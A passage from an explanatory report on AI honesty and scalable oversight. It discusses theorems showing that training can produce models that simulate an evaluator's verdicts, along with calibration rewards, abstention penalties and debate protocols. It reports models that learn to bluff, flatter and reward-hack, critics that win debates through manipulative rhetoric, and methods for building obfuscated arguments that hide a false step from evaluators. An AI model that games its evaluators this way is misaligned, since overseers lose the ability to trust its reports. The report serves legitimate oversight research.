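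Rewarding varied answers would help with the fifty facts, where an evaluation simulator always answers 50% and an honest model doesn't. But the honest model also answers 50% on every coin toss, so the reward would push it to bluff there unless the developer already knew how much variation to expect.

### When the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern

Friedl and colleagues express the problem mathematically as a causal influence diagram, a network of arrows linking the facts, the model's answer and its reward. An arrow into the answer represents information the model has when it answers. Only things the developers can observe may have an arrow directly into the reward.

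If developers could always check a model's answers against the truth, rewarding true answers would be enough to make honesty the model's best policy. Friedl and colleagues compare the model to a football referee who relies on linesmen, with an infallible video review checking the calls afterwards. The referee does best by always making the call most likely to be right, and that call is honest even when a linesman's error makes it wrong.

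Their first impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. It has four premises:

1. The model earns a point when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and nothing otherwise.
2. On at least one question in training, the evaluator makes a "learnable" mistake. This means that, from what the model knows, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.
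3. The model is robustly capable, meaning that it earns the highest expected reward available however circumstances shift.
4. The best way to answer depends on circumstances, and the model's answer affects nothing else that its reward depends on.

It follows that the model is an evaluation simulator. On the question in premise 2, the answer it considers most likely to be true would score lower than the predicted verdict, and a robustly capable model never chooses the lower-scoring answer. The fourth premise allows Friedl and colleagues to use Richens and Everitt's earlier result that a model this capable must accurately represent how its environment works. The model therefore doesn't share the evaluator's mistake, and it gives an answer it considers unlikely to be true.

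Random mistakes don't have this effect. If an evaluator gets a random 20% of questions wrong, the most likely verdict is still the true one, so honest answers score highest.

The conclusion is strong because the third premise assumes a perfectly capable model. No real model is perfectly capable, and one may learn only some of the evaluator's errors, or none. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes experiments from 2023 in which strong models trained on a weak model's labels corrected some of the weak model's mistakes but copied others. The copied mistakes tended to be systematic, like a rater's consistent preference for answers that agree with them.

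The fourth premise leaves out persuasion. A model that can argue for its answer may change the evaluator's verdict, as in the RLHF experiment described at the start of this report, where raters became more willing to approve wrong answers. The proof doesn't cover that case, though an evaluator the model can persuade seems unlikely to give better feedback than one it can't.

### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

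A developer might respond by training only on questions that the evaluator always gets right. The second theorem shows that this can't guarantee honesty either. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. After training, people use the model on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer would wrongly label that code as correct.

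The proof considers a model whose goal is to match the evaluator everywhere. The evaluator is never wrong during training, so this model gets the same perfect score as an honest one. If the training procedure doesn't favor either of two models with equal scores, it may produce either. The theorem requires only one situation outside training where the evaluator would be wrong.

The theorem shows that the bad result can happen, but not how likely it is. Real training procedures favor some patterns over others, and neural networks tend to learn simpler ones first. For a network already trained on most of the internet, the truth may be a simpler pattern than one engineer's opinions, or the opinions may be simpler because people write down far more opinions than verified facts. Experiments would have to settle this for each kind of model.

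*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to influence which pattern a model learns. Each training prompt describes how easily the evaluator goes along with wrong claims, and when people use the model, the prompt describes an evaluator who never goes along with them. In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters judged users' answers to one-digit sums. After ordinary training, it accepted 47.9% of the wrong answers. After training with accurate descriptions of the evaluator, it accepted 21.6% on average, but three of the nine training runs still produced sycophantic models.

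That is encouraging but doesn't cover the hard case. The reward for accepting a wrong answer ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 points, and correcting it always earned one point, so honesty already earned more under some of the descriptions. The researchers could set up these rewards only because they knew the answers to the sums.

Both theorems also assume that training depends only on the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from inside the model as future work. The probes discussed earlier are one source of such feedback, with the weaknesses described there. Two further assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. The model and the developers share one list of variables, so there is no need to map between their pictures of the world. Everyone also makes the best possible use of what they know, which excludes questions like the distant digit of pi.

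Some researchers hope to avoid the problem with a different kind of system. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a "Scientist AI" that would track its uncertainty about statements in ordinary language. People could then ask what it believes instead of what a person would say. Friedl and colleagues write that their results apply to such systems too, even though a Scientist AI pursues no goals of its own. Its designers would still have to show that the probability it assigns to "the diamond is in the vault" is the probability that the diamond is there, not the probability that people would write that it is.

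### Best guesses and credences

These theorems define an honest answer as the model's best guess, so a model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure give the same honest answer. A developer could solve the problem as Friedl and colleagues define it and still leave the evaluator unable to tell a near-certain answer from one that is close to a coin toss.

They chose this definition because it is conceptually clearer and because today's language models mostly make plain assertions. In an appendix, they list other ways to read a question, such as a request for the model's credence, for the average value it expects, or for whether there is any answer it believes. Each reading would need its own definition of honesty. Under the last reading, an honest model asked about the coin tosses would answer "no, there isn't", which is close to what the evaluator wants to hear.

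The theorems don't cover credences, but much of the reasoning carries over. Under a proper scoring rule, the model scores best in expectation by reporting its credence that the evaluator will judge a claim true. If the evaluator is never wrong in training, that equals the model's credence that the claim is true, so training again can't distinguish a model that reports one from a model that reports the other.

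Random errors distort credences but not best guesses, as with the evaluator who is right 80% of the time. The difference is greater when the evaluator gives "yes" and "no" exactly 50% each. The reward in the first theorem gives a point to any answer that the evaluator considers at least as likely as the alternatives, so both answers qualify and the model loses nothing by telling the truth. Under the Brier score, only a report of 50% gets the lowest loss. The evaluator has to ask for credences to find out which answers are guesses, but asking for them rewards the model for hiding the answers it knows.

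Even a scoring rule that checks answers against the truth solves a narrower problem than the one Christiano and colleagues posed. It gives a forecaster who cares about the score a reason to be honest while being scored. Friedl and colleagues compare this to an auction where bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, which works because the winner gets the object. A language model in ordinary use gets no score for its answers, so the developer needs training to have produced a habit of honesty that persists without one.

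### Training models to state their confidence

Researchers have made good progress on stated confidence where correct answers are available. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarises two early studies from 2022. Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, with its actual accuracy as the target. Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true or false and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. They also trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state to predict whether the model would know an answer.

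Models that reason before answering usually learn by reinforcement learning, with one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. This reward takes no account of confidence. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence *q* along with its answer, and changed the reward to

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For an answer with a probability *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A known fact earns one point and a guess about a coin toss, honestly labelled 50%, earns 0.25.

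The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence. The choice of penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty instead (using natural logarithms), an answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, so the model would do better to give a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

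A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, one or both of those paragraphs were removed. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other datasets |
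|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term made the model far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues also prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its own uncertainty, but this helped much less, reducing its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34.

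The model trained with the Brier term was well calibrated, but it couldn't reliably pick out its own errors. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.69, compared with 0.50, which is chance, for the model trained only for correctness. On unfamiliar datasets, the Brier-trained model also sometimes gave several incompatible answers confidences that added up to more than one.

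In all of this training, a program checked each answer letter for letter against an answer key. If the evaluator's verdict replaced the answer key, the same theorem would hold with *p* as the chance of approval. The model would learn to give the answer most likely to be approved and to state accurately how likely that was. If the evaluator were 50% likely to approve the right answer and 50% likely to approve the wrong one, each would earn 0.25 on average with a stated confidence of 50%.

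Suitable answer keys are also running out. A model can learn to recognize its own uncertainty only from questions that it sometimes gets wrong and that somebody can mark. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) notes that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $120,000 to write. Leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, rose from under 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

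Hager and colleagues instead temporarily damaged a model's knowledge of easy science questions, either by adding random noise to the model or by training it to forget them. They trained a probe to recognise when the damaged model would be wrong, then used it on the undamaged model. On hard questions, this probe was better calibrated than one trained without the damage. Training the probe this way requires easy questions with known answers, but not hard ones. We still have to assume that a model's uncertainty about something it has forgotten looks the same as its uncertainty about something nobody has found out.

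### Making it pay to abstain

A simpler approach lets the model decline to answer. Since ordinary accuracy scoring always favours a guess, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and giving nothing for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, 75% means three (the paper misprints this as two), and 90% means nine.

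Here are the expected totals for the hundred questions with a threshold of 75%. The last column shows the result if the evaluator has no answer key and marks answers right or wrong at random.

| What the model does | Accuracy only | Penalty, true answers | Penalty, random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the facts, declines the tosses | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Answers everything | 75 | 0 | −100 |
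| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes the honest model the clear winner when someone has the answers. When nobody does, it makes silence the winner.

Some exams deduct points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold in each question. Without a stated threshold, no model can do best under both small and large penalties, because small penalties favor bold models and large ones favor cautious models.

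Stated thresholds also let the evaluator measure confidence without asking for a number. If a model answers a question when the threshold is 75% but declines when it is 90%, its credence should lie between the two. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it responds this way at every threshold. Such a model would answer the fifty facts and decline the tosses at any threshold from 50% to just below 100%, so the evaluator could tell them apart, which best guesses alone don't allow.

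Current models only partly follow instructions like these. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was first tested without a stated threshold and tended to decline when its confidence was below about 39%, as a test-taker should if a wrong answer loses about 0.63 points. When given thresholds, the model adjusted in the right direction but gave its own confidence too little weight. An extra percentage point of confidence offset a threshold increase of only about 0.66 percentage points, when it should have offset a full point. An evaluator who inferred the model's credences from its refusals would therefore get them somewhat wrong.

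### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience*, a current benchmark from Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers to its 6,000 factual questions in six fields. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. At the benchmark's release in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

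A year later the leading models differed enormously, according to Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model can raise it by knowing more or by guessing less. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but an overall score of 43. It must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9%.

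A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is bluffing. If a wrong answer loses one point, a model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it. A perfectly calibrated model that was 60% sure of every answer should therefore answer everything, yet its hallucination rate would be 100%. Some wrong answers are also sincere mistakes learned from bad sources.

A low rate is just as ambiguous. The lowest rate in the earlier results was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined nearly everything it couldn't answer. A model that knew all the answers and refused to give any would have a rate of zero. To find out whether a cautious model is withholding answers, an evaluator could ask the declined questions again, telling the model to guess and removing any penalty for wrong answers. If the model then got many of them right, it knew more than its first responses showed. This test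 requires an answer key, which AA-Omniscience has for every question.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested fourteen models on 3,000 questions that models shouldn't be able to answer. The questions concern invented people and things, events after a model's training ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a document in the prompt. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.81 on a combined measure of honesty. Nearly all of them could find information that a document did contain, so general competence doesn't explain the differences. Because the models answered without extended reasoning, the scores may understate what they can do with more time.

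One part of the combined score is the share of questions on which a model declines or hedges. This makes sense for invented people, about whom there is nothing to know. But Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that a model may know some of the obscure facts, and a confident correct answer lowers this part of its score. A model that hedged on a fact it knew would get full credit. Scoring this way repeats, on a small scale, the mistake of accepting every report of ignorance, even though the test's creators had the answers.

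### "I don't know" and "nobody can know"

The answer "I don't know" describes only the model's own knowledge, while "nobody can know" is a claim about every other person and model too. Only the first is true of a stranger's birthday, because other people know the date, but both are true of next Tuesday's coin toss. An evaluator who gets the first answer should try another source, but can stop looking if they get the second and believe it.

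The methods in this section treat ignorance and genuine unpredictability alike. Kalai and colleagues give "I don't know" zero points in either case. In one of their examples, "I don't know" is a valid response to a request to decrypt a message, which the sender could easily do. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. By the time a program marks an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 50% describes only the model's state of knowledge.

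Test-writers have covered the two cases separately. Şenol and colleagues contrast their questions with those in SelfAware, an earlier set that no one can answer because the questions are subjective, speculative or without scientific consensus. A test that combined the two kinds could ask models to tell them apart. Its writers would have to match the wording carefully, since a model could otherwise classify questions by style, as the simple word-frequency classifier described earlier did.

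It would be useful for a model to report "I don't know" and "nobody can know" separately, but an evaluator shouldn't give more credit for the second answer. If "nobody can know" ended the questioning, a model with something to hide would have a reason to say it. The claim is also harder to support, because a model has some access to its own uncertainty but has to infer from general knowledge what others could find out. For example, it has to draw on the fact that hospitals record births and nobody records future coin tosses.

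The evaluator could instead ask the model for two probabilities, that its answer is right and that somebody else could do much better. The second should be close to zero for the coin toss and close to one for the birthday, even though the model can only guess the birthday. The evaluator can partly test the second number by asking other people and later models the same question. One well-supported answer would show that "nobody can know" was wrong, but, as with forecasts, repeated failures couldn't prove it right.

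## Debate and arguments that no one can settle

An evaluator who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check one small part of the case for it. For this reason, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to argue with each other in a zero-sum game. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

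*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a debate narrows a disagreement. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. Its opponent disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version. The evaluator then only has to look up which version is installed. At each stage, the first model breaks its claim into smaller ones and the opponent attacks the weakest, until the knowledge gap about the whole program is reduced to something the evaluator can check.

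### Declaring a winner when nobody knows

Suppose two models debate one of the coin tosses among the hundred questions, one arguing for heads and the other for tails. Neither has any information about the toss, but the evaluator has to name a winner, so the more persuasive model gets the reward. Training on such verdicts teaches models to bluff. An evaluator who takes the win as evidence also becomes more confident in the winning side, although 50% was already the best possible credence.

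The debate should instead produce a credence of 50% and a reason why nobody present can improve on it, for example that nobody has measured the throw. A model can defend that position because an opponent who says 80% would have to give evidence.

Counting wins still rewards exaggeration when models debate credences. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out true, the higher number looks better, so the exaggerator wins 98% of the debates. Barnes and Christiano propose rewarding debaters with a proper scoring rule instead. Under the logarithmic penalty, the honest debater loses 0.14 bits on average and the exaggerator 0.27, because the exaggerator's penalty is much larger in the other 2% of cases.

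If a credence of 50% is unchanged after such a debate, the evaluator has some reason to think that neither model knows the answer, since a model that knew could have scored better by producing evidence. But two copies of one model might both withhold evidence, or a model might know the answer and be unable to demonstrate it.

### One false step in a hundred

Barnes and Christiano ran debates in 2020 with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

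Suppose a debater defends a false claim with an argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from a separate calculation, but can only say that each step is 99% likely to be right. An evaluator who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 95 steps for a 95% chance.

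Now suppose an honest debater defends a true claim with 100 true steps, each of which looks only 99% certain to everyone involved. A dishonest opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't say where. The evaluator hears the same exchange as before, and any step they check will be right in the honest argument and almost certainly right in the dishonest one.

Credences about single steps can't settle the matter, because the conclusion also depends on how the possible errors are related:

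| How the errors are related | Chance that a given step is right | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is wrong | 99% | 0% |
| Each step may be wrong independently | 99% | 37% |
| All the steps stand or fall together | 99% | 99% |

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* identifies this as a general weakness of existing oversight methods, which have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

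Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that has about an even chance of being true, then asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first assertion is wrong if *A* is false and the second is wrong if *A* is true, so finding the error is as hard as finding out whether *A* is true. The debater can split each assertion in the same way, and after seven rounds there are 128 assertions, of which one is false.

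Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A fast test can show that a very large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A debater who insists that the number is prime can claim that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the opponent could explain to the evaluator why factors are hard to find. But they were able to build less conspicuous obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

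In these cases, the honest debater knows something the evaluator doesn't but can't explain it to them, so a knowledge gap looks just like a question nobody can settle. Barnes and Christiano expect this to be common. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check, because much of their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases.

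### The prover and the estimator

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the second debater, the estimator, only has to state sensible probabilities, which is easier than finding the flaw in an argument. The first debater, the prover, then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes.
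2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer draws a set of answers at random from those probabilities and works out what they imply for the question above. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
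5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the evaluator judges a claim small enough to check, and the prover gains or loses in the same way.

Let *p* be the estimator's earlier probability, and let *s* be 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Let *m* be 1 if the subclaims imply yes and 0 if they imply no. With *k* rounds still to come, the prover receives

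*r*ᵏ × *s* × (*m* − *p*),

and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, *k* is 0 and *m* is the evaluator's verdict. The number *r* is less than one, so the stakes rise as the debate goes on. If the debaters break questions up *d* times, the prover also receives *r*ᵈ⁺¹ at the start if an answer drawn from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's own answer.

Suppose that eight out of twelve studies found that a drug works, and the prover correctly claims that more than half did. The evaluator has time to check one study. Let *d* be 1 and *r* be 1/4. An honest estimator says 100%, and the prover receives 1/16, or about 0.06.

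A dishonest estimator might say 20% instead. The prover calls this too low and lists the studies. If the estimator then gives honest probabilities for the studies, they imply that the answer is certainly yes, and the prover gains ¼ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2. To stay consistent with 20%, the estimator has to understate at least one favourable study by 20 percentage points or more. The prover picks that study, the evaluator confirms it, and the prover again gains at least 0.2. With the small payment at the start, the prover gets about 0.21 either way, so lying leaves the estimator about 0.15 worse off.

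### How fragile an argument can be

The estimator couldn't hide its lie by spreading small doubts over the studies, because small doubts don't overturn a clear majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong, for every ε and however the errors are related. The protocol sets *r* to 1/ρ.

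An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition limits how much each subclaim's overall probability can change.

The argument about the drug is stable with ρ = 4. Its conclusion is reversed only if at least two of the eight favourable studies are wrong. If exactly two, chosen at random, are wrong, each study has a ¼ chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, which is four times as likely. For the same chance of error in each study, no other pattern of errors makes the conclusion more likely to be wrong.

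The hundred-step argument is stable only if ρ is at least 100. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is always wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails. An estimator can exploit this even when every step is true. It can claim that exactly one unknown step is wrong, which lets it consistently give each step 99% and the conclusion 0%. If *r* is still 1/4, the prover then gains only 0.01 when the evaluator confirms a step. A dishonest prover whose argument does contain one hidden error gains nothing on average, because 99% is then the correct probability for each step.

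The protocol therefore gives almost no reward for either argument. Setting *r* to 1/100 would protect the honest prover from this trick but shrink its guaranteed reward to 1/10,000, which is too little to be much use in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones of the same form. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a proof-checking language and use the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence.

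Their main theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest prover can win. If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful the estimator is. Soundness means that a dishonest prover can't do as well. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

P(the prover's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

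where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that is wrong half the time can therefore expect at most about half of what an honest one can earn. Soundness doesn't require stability, so fragile arguments make the protocol less useful without making it reward false answers.

The estimator needs only modestly more computation than the prover as long as each round has few subclaims. The bound on its size grows with 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, and 2³ᑫ is about 69 billion when *q* is 12. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find a comparable estimator some other way.

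### Subclaims that are uncertain to both sides

Suppose an argument depends on a coin toss that neither side can predict. The estimator gives heads a 50% chance. The prover can't tell whether this is too high or too low, so it gains nothing on average by challenging the estimate. The 50% stands and goes into the estimate for the main claim.

If the estimator gave 50% to a fact the prover could demonstrate, it would lose half the stake in the round that exposed the error. On the hundred questions, a well-trained estimator should therefore give 50% to the tosses and close to 0% or 100% to the facts, if the prover has stable arguments for them. An evaluator could use these probabilities to tell the facts from the tosses.

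If a probability of 50% still stands after the prover's challenges, we know only that this prover couldn't improve on it. For example, whether a large number's smallest factor is below *X* has a definite answer, but if neither debater can work it out, the estimator can treat the question like a coin toss.

The prover can't answer "I can't tell", because the rules require a yes or no. Only the estimator's probabilities express the uncertainty, so a developer who trained with the protocol and then kept only the prover would lose it. The theorem also doesn't cover coin tosses, because it assumes that each question has a correct answer and a checkable argument for that answer, which isn't true of a toss that hasn't happened yet. The protocol's behavior on such a toss follows from the payoffs but not from the proof.

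### When the evaluator may be wrong

The last round depends on the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes systematic mistakes, a debater can steer the argument towards those mistakes, much as an evaluation simulator learns to give the answers an evaluator wrongly believes. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has proposed a partial defence.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the evaluator is wrong on at most a fraction ε of some set of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The debater opposing a claim may change the evaluator's answers to any of these questions, up to that fraction. If no choice of changes would flip the result, the result doesn't depend on where the errors are. If some choice would flip it, UK AISI suggests that the protocol report uncertainty.

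Suppose the evaluator has checked all twelve drug studies and agrees that eight are favourable. If the opponent may rewrite one answer, seven favourable studies remain and the conclusion stands. If the opponent may rewrite two, only half are favourable, and the evaluator should report uncertainty. For the hundred-step argument, one rewritten answer is always enough to break the argument, so allowing for a 1% error rate makes the conclusion uncertain even if every step is true.

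This test shows whether a conclusion depends on a few verdicts that the evaluator might have got wrong, not whether the model is ignorant or the event unpredictable. A model may know the answer to a question that fails the test, in which case a better evaluator or an argument with more independent support might settle it. The claim that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads could pass if several independent facts support it, even though nobody can predict the toss. An evaluator who reported "uncertain" in both cases would hide the difference between an argument that needs more support and a question that needs no further work.

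The result also depends on the set of questions used to measure the error rate. Suppose an evaluator is right on 99% of a million ordinary questions, so the opponent could rewrite 10,000 answers. If a debate consults the evaluator only twelve times, all twelve answers might be among those 10,000, and the opponent could reverse any conclusion. A commenter on UK AISI's proposal raises a similar objection. The error rate could instead be measured on the questions that trained debaters ask the evaluator, but those may be strange questions on which nobody knows how accurate people are.

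Someone also has to choose ε. One suggestion in the discussion is to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and measure how often their answers differ from the evaluator's. Another is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly. The second method is practical, but it bases the assumed error rate on what the developer needs, and the evaluator's true error rate may be higher.

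### Experiments with human and model judges

None of the recent experiments described here included questions without a knowable answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, is explicitly limited to domains where researchers can verify the answers. The results therefore show how well debate helps judges who lack knowledge that someone else has, but a judge could have assumed that every question had an answer without doing any worse.

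In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known science and technology. They chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single model assigned to argue for one answer did not significantly change accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

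Debate did improve accuracy, but the final accuracy is low for a choice between two statements. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 people, which isn't enough to rule out guessing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller improvement but higher final accuracy. Debate raised people's accuracy on factual claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, to 70.1%, and helped people who already held mainstream beliefs the most.

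Carro and colleagues also asked judges how confident they were. Across two of their conditions, 61.3% of answers after the debate were right. Judges gave just over a quarter of these answers with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were right. An evaluator could use low confidence as a reason to look further, but can't conclude from it that a question is unanswerable, because every low-confidence answer in this experiment was about a question with a known answer.

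Models gained less from judging debates than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a decline that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) similarly found that debate beats advice from a single model only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

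People are also open to rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and choose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But if these tricks can move verdicts when the evidence points to one suspect, they could presumably decide a debate about a coin toss, where neither side has any evidence.

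Confirmation bias makes it harder for people to judge a model they already trust. Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a model was right most of the time and let them question it about law, medicine and an artificial language. People's average confidence in the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have got by always accepting the model's answer. Showing them arguments for both answers didn't improve accuracy overall, though it helped on questions where the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. An evaluator's growing confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have learned what they didn't know.

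Other experiments use debate for training, as Irving and colleagues intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and held steady. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

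Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that their critic, which earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct, used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. In early runs without a word limit on critiques, it won almost every debate. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes critics that first agreed with a solution and then denounced it in their last turn, and a judge that increasingly rejected correct solutions. When a critic trained this way objects to an answer, an evaluator learns little about whether the answer is really in doubt.

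Prover-estimator debate penalizes the second debater for unjustified doubt as well as unjustified confidence, which ought to discourage such attacks. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first full test of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They used reasoning tasks with verifiable answers and found misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards carefully to the theory.
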